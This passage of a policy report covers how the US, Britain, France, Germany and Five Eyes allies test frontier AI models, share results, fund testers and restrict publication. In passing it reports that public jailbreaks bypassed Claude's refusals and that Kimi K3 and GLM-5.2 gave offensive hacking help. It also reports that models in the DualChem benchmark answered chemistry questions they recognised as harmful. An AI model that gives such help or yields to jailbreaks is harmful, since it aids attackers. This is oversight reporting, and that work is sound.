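| Role in regulation | Supports regulators | None, but both members are regulators |
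| Power under the AI Act to demand a general-purpose model | None | None |
| Nuclear weapons laboratory in the country | Yes, outside the institute | No |

Both countries depend on the goodwill of mostly American companies for access to models. *IA & cybersécurité* (2026), an April note from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French government advisory council, described reactions to Mythos that ranged from panic to denial. Neither reaction is surprising, since people had to judge the model from its developer's announcement. France has one advantage in Mistral, a domestic company that builds large models and has released several with open weights. Pralle and colleagues conclude that Germany will rely heavily on what foreign institutes choose to share about the strongest closed models until its own institute is ready.

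Neither institute is independent of its government. The officials who steer INESIA serve a government that wants France to become an AI power, so a finding that a French model was dangerous would be unwelcome. Germany has asked its institute to assess the opportunities of AI as well as the risks, which could create the same pressure. Because ANSSI and BSI do not collect signals intelligence, a developer may worry less about giving them a hacking model without safeguards than about giving it to an agency that breaks into foreign networks. The developer still cannot be sure that the model will stay with ANSSI or BSI.

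The agencies have so far been more open about their ordinary work than about their AI work. When ANSSI or BSI certifies a product, it normally publishes a report that names the version and the laboratory and summarises the tests, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The German institute is also meant to pass security findings to businesses and civil society. It could do so by publishing a similar short report on each model it tests, with the dangerous answers removed.

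## Sharing tests within the Five Eyes alliance

Britain and the United States share most of their secrets through the Five Eyes alliance, which grew out of a signals intelligence agreement they signed in 1946. France and Germany are not members, although ANSSI and BSI write cybersecurity advice with British and American agencies. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had joined by 1956. None of these three has a nuclear weapons laboratory, and all have much smaller intelligence agencies than the United States, so they stand to gain the most if the members share their tests of AI models.

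### Clearances, networks and markings

Each member accepts the others' security vetting of staff. When a GCHQ analyst visits the NSA, GCHQ confirms her clearance and the NSA does not investigate her again. The agencies also post staff to one another's headquarters and run shared networks for secret documents.

Markings on a document show which allies may see it. An American report marked "REL TO USA, GBR" may be released to Britain. Adding the codes for Australia, Canada and New Zealand allows release to all five countries, while NOFORN, short for "no foreign nationals", bars release to any ally. A government that receives a document may not pass it on without permission from the agency that wrote it. If the NSA wrote questions about hacking and released them to GCHQ, GCHQ could use them to test a model on its own secure computers, but it would need the NSA's permission to show them to the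 Canadians or tell the model's developer which answers were right.

The rules for sharing nuclear information are stricter. American law allows the government to share Restricted Data with another country only under a special agreement. Britain is the only Five Eyes ally whose agreement, a 1958 treaty, covers nuclear weapon design. Australia now receives American information about submarine reactors, but this is of little use for assessing a chatbot's advice on building a nuclear weapon.

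NNSA could therefore discuss a model's answers about warheads with scientists at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads. Lawyers might first have to decide whether testing a commercial chatbot serves the treaty's defence purposes. Officials in Canada, Australia and New Zealand would get at most a conclusion, without the technical reasons for it.

The civilian testing institutes are not members of the Five Eyes sharing system. A cleared researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute may read an American document if its marking allows, but she needs a secure room and a connection to the right network, and she usually has to go through GCHQ or another agency to get them.

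### Advice from the five cybersecurity agencies

The alliance's most visible work on AI is public advice. In April 2024 the NSA, its American partners and the cybersecurity agencies of the other four members published guidance on deploying AI systems securely. It was for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else, and its topics included controlling access to a system and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In May 2025 several of the same agencies published advice on protecting the data used to train and run AI.

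In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies told business and government leaders that they expected frontier models to exceed what industry was prepared for. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months", according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*. The Canadian centre is part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. Catriona Robinson, head of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, joined the statement, according to that centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026). Her centre is also part of a signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau.

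The statement is weak evidence that the agencies share secret test results. Britain's AI Security Institute had published its findings on Mythos two months earlier, and anyone who had read them could have written a similar warning. But the agencies in Canada and New Zealand are well placed to receive secret results, because their parent organisations already have the networks and cleared staff needed to handle them.

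### The US–UK agreement and the joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes were each only a few months old when their governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a common approach to evaluations, including methods and infrastructure, to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and to look into exchanging staff.

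The two institutes planned to share information across all their work, but only as far as national laws "and contracts" allowed. The contracts matter because each institute gets closed models through its own agreement with the developer, who may not want one government to pass on what its testers learned. The AI Security Institute also said in its own announcement that the two institutes would share access to models, a promise that does not appear in the official summary.

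In late 2024, after testing a public model, the institutes examined two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published their findings on 19 November and 18 December, a few weeks after each model came out. They tested both models' abilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and also tested Claude's safeguards.

The American and British institutes each ran their own tests and reported the results together. In cybersecurity, the American institute used 40 public hacking challenges, and the British institute used a mix of public and private ones.

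| Model | Challenges solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 |
| o1-preview, the best earlier model | 14 |
| o1 | 18 |

The difference of one challenge between Claude and o1-preview is not meaningful, but o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, as well as three cryptography problems that none of them had. The American testers also found that publicly known jailbreaks bypassed Claude's built-in refusals in most cases.

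The arrangement gave each government a second opinion and more tests than it could have written alone in the few weeks available. Neither institute had to hand over its private challenges or a copy of the model.

### A joint test of a Chinese model

The two bodies published their next joint evaluation in July 2026. They tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July, and reported seven days later, before Moonshot was due to let people download the model. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, according to CAISI (2026).

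One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The other was "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that the British institute had used on Mythos.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
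|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it liked | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Ten attempts is a small sample, but if Kimi K3 were as good as a model that finished six times, it would do this badly only about 3 times in 100. The result is also a warning, because a model that anyone could soon download had now completed an attack that four closed models had already completed. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. As in the Mythos test, the network had no active defenders.

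The report is the best public evidence that Britain and the United States still share findings. It is also evidence that they share tests, although it does not show whether American staff ran the British network themselves. The institutes estimated the models' overall cyber ability with the kind of statistical method that CAISI had used on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Sharing a test helps most when both sides run it exactly the same way. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on the British network, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. If an ally repeated the test and also got three successes in ten, the combined six in twenty would narrow the range to about 12% to 54%. But if the ally gave the agent more computing time or better tools, the two tests would measure different things and their results should not be combined.

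Kimi K3 was also an easy case for cooperation because neither government has to protect Moonshot's commercial interests and the tests did not depend on secret intelligence. The public record for 2025 and 2026 contains no comparable joint report on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

### Agreements with Australia and Canada

Britain has since made similar agreements with two other members. On 25 May 2026 ministers signed one in Canberra between the AI Security Institute and its Australian counterpart, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Australia's institute was still being set up, as the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026) noted, so at first it could learn more from the agreement than it could contribute.

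The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that Britain had renewed a 2024 partnership with Canada in October. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) is separate from the American centre that formerly used the same initials. Britain and Canada said they would use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), which reprinted the notice. This is the clearest public link between the civilian institutes' work and the alliance's secret networks.

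| What the governments agreed to share | US–UK, 2024 | UK–Australia, 2026 | UK–Canada, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | Yes, within laws and contracts | Yes | Yes, including sensitive reports |
| Tests | Common methods and at least one joint test | Best practice | Best practice, with coordinated tests to be explored |
| Staff | Exchanges to be explored | Exchanges possible | Exchanges to be explored |
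| Access to models | Only in the British institute's announcement | No promise | No promise |

Australia and Canada have also agreed to exchange methods, tools and evaluations, according to the Australian Government's *Australia and Canada agree to strengthen cooperation on AI safety*. New Zealand has no institute in the international network of AI testing bodies, and its cybersecurity centre is the obvious place for allies to send their findings.

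Plans for staff exchanges remain vague. In 2024 the British and American governments promised only to look into them, and in 2026 Britain used almost the same wording with Canada. None of the announcements gave a date or a number of people. The British institute opened an office in San Francisco in 2024, which lets its staff meet American developers and colleagues without a formal exchange.

The delay is surprising, because the alliance makes it unusually easy to move people with security clearances between member countries. An Australian weapons scientist could spend six months with British testers without repeating the full vetting process. But all the institutes are short of experienced testers, and a new institute in Canberra can hardly spare its first few.

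The allies' armed forces and defence scientists cooperate through separate channels. Carter's *UK, US, and Canada Collab on AI and Cyber Research for Defence* reports that the three countries signed an agreement to research, develop and test AI and cyber technologies. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the British defence ministry and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems that can work together at sea and in the air. These agreements cover equipment for the allies' own forces and networks, so they could produce shared military tests without helping anyone judge an unreleased commercial model.

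### Access to American models in 2026

Britain gets access to unreleased models from the developers, not through the alliance. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, according to the press article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Canada and Australia did not have access, although in many fields they have the same rights to American intelligence as Britain.

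The export controls that Howard Lutnick imposed on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June covered all foreign nationals, with no exception for allies, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They also applied to foreigners inside the United States. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, one speaker complained that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to comply.

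The five countries' security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. They promised to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models", according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026). They also discussed which model characteristics might call for more government scrutiny and compared lessons from national exercises on AI emergencies.

Less than a week later, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first giving it to the British institute. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

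Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British until the US government had tested them. An American official said the White House wanted to secure its own systems before partners got the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

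The White House's role in the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1 is less clear. British officials had told the Financial Times that American technology companies were becoming more protectionist, which would mean the decision was Anthropic's. The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the policy was not a complete ban. Britain may have had to wait until the Americans had finished.

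On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described the access as a reversal by Washington and cited a report that Narayan had lobbied for it. He was cautious about how long the access would last: "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed".

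None of these episodes involved one government lending another its copy of a model. Lending one would be risky even between close allies, because a developer that trusted the NSA with a model might refuse the agency's next request if it learned that the NSA had passed the model on.

### What a classified benchmark does to sharing

The NSA's classified benchmark of hacking ability probably makes sharing easier between intelligence agencies and harder between the institutes. The NSA and GCHQ have exchanged material more sensitive than this for 80 years. If the NSA marked the benchmark for release to Britain, GCHQ could run the same tasks on the same models, and both agencies would know exactly what a score meant. The NSA might still hold back tasks built on software flaws it has kept secret even from its allies, and those tasks would be among the most informative.

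The British institute's natural partner in Washington is CAISI, which does not help run the benchmark. British testers who wanted its results would have to ask GCHQ, and any answer would come with restrictions. They could use an American score to decide which model to examine first, but could not mention it in a report. They might also have to be careful about publishing their own results if these revealed the secret threshold. Smaller allies get much of their knowledge of frontier models from the institute's public reports, so they would also learn less if it published less.

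Time is the other difficulty. If British testers have to wait until the 30 days of government access under Trump's order are over, they have only the time between a model's limited release to partners and its public release, and none if the developer combines the two. The week spent on Kimi K3 suggests that even a short gap allows a useful first look at hacking ability, but it would be too short for a trial with novices in a biology laboratory.

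### Partners outside the alliance

Japan, South Korea and the EU's members work with Five Eyes countries through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

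Britain, Singapore and Japan led the network's 2025 test of AI agents, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The United States has stayed involved, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* set out practices that the network's members agreed on.

When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, it had just completed its first good-practice guide for independent testers. The guide covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep proper logs, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Testers who follow it should get results that testers in other countries can interpret.

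Canada's institute published a paper alongside the guide, arguing that testers should disclose a test's purpose and methods but withhold sensitive questions on weapons and hacking. Japan's testers can therefore learn how Canada tests for biological risks, but they would need a separate arrangement between the two governments to get the questions.

Japan and South Korea are outside the Five Eyes but could make an agreement with the United States to share AI tests. Both already have agreements with it on protecting classified military information, and Japan introduced clearances for sensitive economic information in 2025. But an American official has to approve each release to them, whereas much Five Eyes material goes to the other members routinely. As more American testing becomes secret, Japan and South Korea will depend more on summaries from Washington or on what Britain publishes.

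EU leaders have concentrated on getting the models themselves. At the G7 summit in June 2026, days after Lutnick's ban, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that sharing technology was in the "mutual interest" of American and European companies, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). G7 leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models, techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported. In Trump's order, trusted partners are organisations that receive a covered model early, mostly to protect critical infrastructure. The G7 scheme would extend the term to whole countries, so a hospital or bank in Germany might get a model before German government testers had examined it.

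## The budget gap between civilian testers and defence

Once a government has a model, it still has to pay for the tests, and the American centre that deals with most developers has very little money. It received $10 million for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received the same amount in each of the two previous years. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News put the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies that the British institute gets roughly $80 million a year.

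The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 is far larger. MeriTalk reported that it includes $58.5 billion for AI and for joint command and control, the systems that connect commanders with sensors and weapons across the armed forces. Breaking Defense (2026) reported a request of $54.6 billion for DAWG, the Pentagon's autonomy group, which took over a Biden-era plan to buy thousands of cheap drones.

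The NSA does not publish its budget. In September 2026 The Washington Sun reported, citing only two unnamed sources, that the agency was spending "billions" on testing AI models that year.

| Purpose | Amount | Year | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American testing centre | $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Received | FedScoop |
| British AI Security Institute | About $80 million | 2026 | Worked out from the one-eighth comparison | ABC News |
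| Pentagon autonomy group | $225.9 million | Fiscal 2026 | Received | Breaking Defense |
| Pentagon autonomy group | $54.6 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Requested | Breaking Defense |
| Pentagon AI and joint command and control | $58.5 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Requested | MeriTalk |
| NSA testing of AI models | "Billions" | 2026 | Two anonymous sources | The Washington Sun |

The Pentagon's two requests total about $113 billion, more than 11,000 times the American centre's budget. If The Washington Sun's sources are right and "billions" means at least $2 billion, the NSA's testing budget is at least 200 times the centre's and 25 times the British institute's. The British institute gets about eight times as much as the American centre. This ratio is the most reliable because the two bodies do similar work, although the British one also does a good deal of research.

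### Why the largest ratios mislead

Most defence money for AI buys equipment. Officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that the $70 billion requested for drones and counter-drone weapons would all go into existing systems and technologies. The budget classes the autonomy group's $54.6 billion as research and development, but one official said the Pentagon can also buy equipment with research money. The group's staff do test products alongside the companies that make them, but their aim is to find out whether a drone works for a soldier.

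Congress may also never fund the request. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, puts $350 billion of the $1.45 trillion total under mandatory spending, which Congress would have to approve separately from its annual defence bill. Most of the AI and drone money is in that part, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted, and only $1 billion of the autonomy group's request is in the base budget.

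The administration hoped to pass the mandatory part through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House appropriators called this approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed an additional $3 billion for the autonomy group in the ordinary defence bill, about a twentieth of what the Pentagon wanted. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence spending panel, thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to a summary beside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

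A fairer comparison uses only money received. In fiscal 2026 the autonomy group received $225.9 million and the testing centre $10 million, a ratio of about 23 to 1, far below 11,000 to 1. This still compares funding for drones with funding for tests.

The gap between military and civilian budgets is also large when only testing is compared. Pete Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year by cutting the Pentagon's operational test office, and that saving alone was 30 times the centre's whole budget. Most of the Pentagon's AI money has nothing to do with testing, but if only 1% of the autonomy group's request paid for tests, that would be $546 million, or 55 times what the centre gets.

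The centre's $10 million also leaves out help that costs it little or nothing. Other agencies lend experts through TRAINS, and developers supply their models. Britain's institute has priority access to public supercomputers. A full account would count this help on the civilian side, but no government has published one.

### What the NSA's "billions" might include

In May the White House approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced chips for the CIA, the NSA and other spy agencies, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in a New York Times reprint. Congress still had to approve it, according to Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*. The chips are for using AI as well as testing it. If the NSA alone spent $2 billion on tests in 2026, that would be more than a fifth of the request for all the agencies. The agencies were so short of chips that spring that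 they were struggling to test new models, so it is hard to see how one of them could have spent billions on tests.

The figure is easier to believe if it includes more than testing. An agency might count the whole cost of a classified cloud that its analysts also use every day, as well as its contracts with AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the NSA was testing how well Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. These tests measure a dangerous capability so that the agency can use it. The same article puts AI spending across the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA in the billions, so The Washington Sun's sources may have had a broader total in mind.

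If the NSA did spend $2 billion and a tenth of it went on finding out what an attacker could do with a model, that would be $200 million, or 20 times the centre's budget. If the share were a hundredth, it would be $20 million, or only twice the centre's budget. If the report is true, the ratio of total spending is at least 200 to 1, but that is little guide to how much more the NSA spends on the kind of testing the centre does.

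### Why testing costs so much

A tester's computing bill grows with five things multiplied together:

cost = models × versions × tasks × attempts × price of one attempt

Suppose a centre tests ten models a year, each with and without its safeguards, on 20 long hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each task. At $200 per attempt, the 4,000 attempts would cost $800,000, which a centre with $10 million can afford.

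However, ten attempts give only a very rough estimate, as they did in the British tests of Mythos. To measure a rate of 30% to within ten percentage points, testers need about 80 attempts. The same programme would then cost $6.4 million, nearly two-thirds of the centre's budget, before staff costs. Halving that margin of error would take four times as many attempts.

Staff are the other large cost. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million pays for 33 people for a year and leaves nothing for computers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He wanted the centre to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", short periods in government between other jobs. That would make lower pay easier to accept, but the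 centre would lose experience each time someone left and, in secret work, a person with a security clearance.

Secret tests cost even more, because the tester needs chips inside a secure building all year. If the chips run tests for eight weeks and sit idle for the rest of the year, each week of testing costs six and a half times as much as it would if they were in constant use. Grace Blackwell, the Nvidia hardware that the spy agencies want, also needs liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. Even if Congress approved the $9 billion immediately, the agencies would have to wait for Amazon and other suppliers to build classified data centres that could house the hardware.

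An agency with a large budget can build its own testing facility. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, has set up a group of AI chips to test the models it uses for tasks such as directing satellites, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*.

### Whether a security label brings more money

Britain took the word "safety" out of its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States did the same in June. Supporters of a security framing often argue that it makes money easier to get. If so, the institutes' budgets should have risen after the name changes.

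Funding for civilian testing in the United States did not rise in the first year. According to Federal Budget IQ, the next appropriation, agreed in January 2026, set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, of which up to $10 million could go to the centre, though NIST was free to spend less. Congress raised NIST's research account by $392 million that year, but $405 million of the account was for projects that members of Congress had picked themselves, and funding for NIST's own laboratories fell slightly.

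NIST asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million, the budget office's figure for the current level, to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The planned work includes testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysing the best Chinese models. Over the same period the administration wanted to cut NIST's laboratory programmes overall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, which meant a cut of about $132 million for the laboratories other than the centre.

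NIST gave reasons other than security, though, and the first was the worldwide adoption of American AI and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance". The American renaming was also an odd test of a security label's effect, because the new name, Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did not include the word "security". A promise to help American companies win may have strengthened the request as much as fear of weapons did.

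Britain did put "security" in its institute's new name, but the British evidence is even weaker on whether the change brought more money. The Frontier AI Taskforce started with £100 million in 2023 as an initial sum rather than a yearly budget, so it cannot be compared directly with the roughly $80 million a year the institute gets now. When the government founded the institute later that year, it promised to maintain the 2024–25 level of investment for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute still needed it. Much of today's funding could therefore come from a promise made under the old name. A proper test would compare 2024–25 with 2025–26, the first full financial year under the new name, and would still have to allow for how much models improved in between.

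Security agencies seem to gain more funding from security arguments than civilian testers do. The spy agencies' chip request was 900 times the centre's annual budget, and Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found that federal spending on AI contracts was rising sharply and remained concentrated in the Defense Department. But the Pentagon's own operational test office lost most of its staff. Politicians are more willing to pay for AI that might defeat an enemy than for a test that might delay it.

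### Bills to enlarge the centre

Several members of Congress want to give the American centre more money. Bills for this are usually authorisations, which permit spending up to a certain amount. A separate appropriation has to provide the money.

| Proposal | Amount a year | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, fiscal 2027–2032 | $20 million | Passed the House science committee in June 2026 |
| Amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | Withdrawn |
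| Draft Great American AI Act, fiscal 2027–2029 | $100 million | Released for comment in June 2026 |
| Administration's budget request, fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Before Congress |

H.R. 9363 would give the centre a permanent legal basis. The committee passed the bill unanimously but put off the decision on a larger sum, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, withdrew his own $100 million amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need, though he told Kratsios in July that the right amount was probably close to that. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have voted for the amendment. The text published by the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a study to recommend how much money the centre should get, but the commerce secretary would not have to carry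 out the study.

The bill is meant to strengthen the centre, but it authorises $8 million a year less than the administration has requested. If Congress passed the bill and kept to that figure, the centre would get less than the White House wanted.

The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Lori Trahan, would give the centre $100 million, more than Britain's institute gets. It would also stop states from passing their own laws on the development of frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Legislators who like the funding may reject the ban on state laws.

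By August, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, the Associated Press reported. The company has its own reasons for this. A centre with more staff can finish a test before a launch date, and a strong federal tester makes it harder for states to argue that nobody is checking. Its support is still evidence that at least one developer does not find the centre's tests a burden.

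None of this had changed the centre's budget by mid-November, six weeks into fiscal 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft dated 12 November, and Congress was discussing another stopgap bill, which normally keeps agencies spending at the previous year's rate.

### Who should pay

Developers could pay for their own tests. The Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and makers of security products in France and Germany pay licensed laboratories to test them. A budget of $100 million a year, split among five large developers, would cost each one $20 million, which is small compared with what they spend on computing.

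But a drug company has to pay because it cannot sell a drug without approval. American AI developers can decline to be tested, and a fee would give them a reason to. Congress could avoid this by charging every large developer, whether or not it volunteered. Congress would also have to let the centre keep the money, since federal law normally sends such receipts to the Treasury. The Senate draft makes this exception for the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, which may keep $12 million in fees towards its $590 million budget.

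Fees would not cover all of the work. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would be very unlikely to pay an American agency to test their models, and NIST gave those tests as one of its reasons for the increase. A centre that relied on five companies to pay its staff would also find it harder to publish a result that one of them disliked.

Shared facilities would reduce the cost of secure computers, the hardest cost for a small centre to bear. If four agencies each needed a secure machine for eight weeks a year, one machine could serve them all with 20 weeks to spare. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* describes a plan for testbeds at the Energy Department's national laboratories, run jointly with NIST and the National Science Foundation. The Great American AI Act draft has a similar programme that private laboratories could join.

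In practice, the agency that owns the machine will use it first, and a civilian tester may have to wait even if a model is due for release within days. The owners would also have to agree on which secrets the machine could hold, and nuclear questions need separate approval.

Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would use the Pentagon's federally funded research centres as assessors. She considered the cost manageable because the centres already work under Pentagon contracts, but those contracts also make them dependent on the Pentagon. One of the centres she suggested belongs to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which lost all its work for the Pentagon's test office in the 2025 cuts.

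Taxpayers should probably fund the centre's staff and its tests of weapons risks, since the whole public benefits and no developer could then threaten to withdraw the money. Shared machines would lower the cost. A levy on large developers could cover some of the rest if Congress made it compulsory, but while testing is voluntary, a fee would mostly reward companies that don't take part.

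## What classification does to publication and oversight

The American testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year and, unlike the NSA, used to publish reports that anyone could read and dispute. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told it to stop. It has released some work since, but the only models assessed in that work are Chinese.

### How the reports stopped

On 5 May NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website that month without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished Trump's order on AI.

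*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the Hindustan Times reprint of the Journal's 9 June story, also cites people familiar with the matter as saying that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration put the order into effect. Implementing the order was the only official reason they reported. They also described a struggle over who would control testing. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and resented an order that gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve CAISI's role.

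Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, was the only official who spoke on the record. She praised Cairncross and said that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Her published reply neither confirmed nor denied the halt. In July two more unnamed sources told Transformer that CAISI was still testing models as before. If they were right, the instruction changed only what the public learned.

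On 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He welcomed the NSA's involvement but argued that public findings help American businesses, for example by warning them about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Howard Lutnick and asked him to provide, by 1 September, the specific justification for blocking the reports and removing the page about the agreements. He also complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on how much Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, a subject that Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to study. Khanna relied on press reports, so his letter is not independent evidence that anyone gave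 the order.

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The halt is credible because several outlets reported it and the White House did not deny it when given the chance. But the Associated Press' description is too broad.

### What still came out

The centre, its parent institute and a private partner all released work on AI testing after the reported instruction.

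| Date in 2026 | Release | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 | General ability, hacking and safeguards of a Chinese model |
| 23 July | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain | Hacking ability of a Chinese model |
| 27 July | NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | A platform for testing models on hidden data |
| After 14 August | An item on GLM-5.3 | A Chinese model |
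| Autumn | Key practices for incident response | Advice for organisations that train and test AI |
| 28 October | DualChem, from Scale AI | Chemistry questions that could serve good or bad ends |

The first of these was a substantial report. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model's overall ability as similar to that of an American model released six months earlier, and its hacking ability as only about four months behind. On safeguards, CAISI found that the model would help a user write working attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. The summary includes no finding about propaganda, which fits Khanna's complaint.

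All three models are Chinese. Officials may have meant the halt to cover only American models, or they may have relaxed it by July, but nobody has said which. Even before June, CAISI had published only a handful of its 40-odd evaluations, so lifting the halt would not by itself make the rest public.

NIST's new platform lets developers and researchers test models on "blind" datasets that NIST keeps private, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026). It starts with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) likewise describes it as a way to grade models in selected areas. The platform does not replace reports on whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

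DualChem contains 600 chemistry questions, and Scale used them to test about 30 frontier models. The models typically answered about half correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. They often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

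The government chose chemistry as the subject, but Scale announced the results. Scale told FedScoop that it could not share details of any other work with the centre. Scale also sells AI tests, and Meta, which builds frontier models, bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. Readers have more reason to question a company's selection of results than a public laboratory's.

### Who loses when a benchmark is secret

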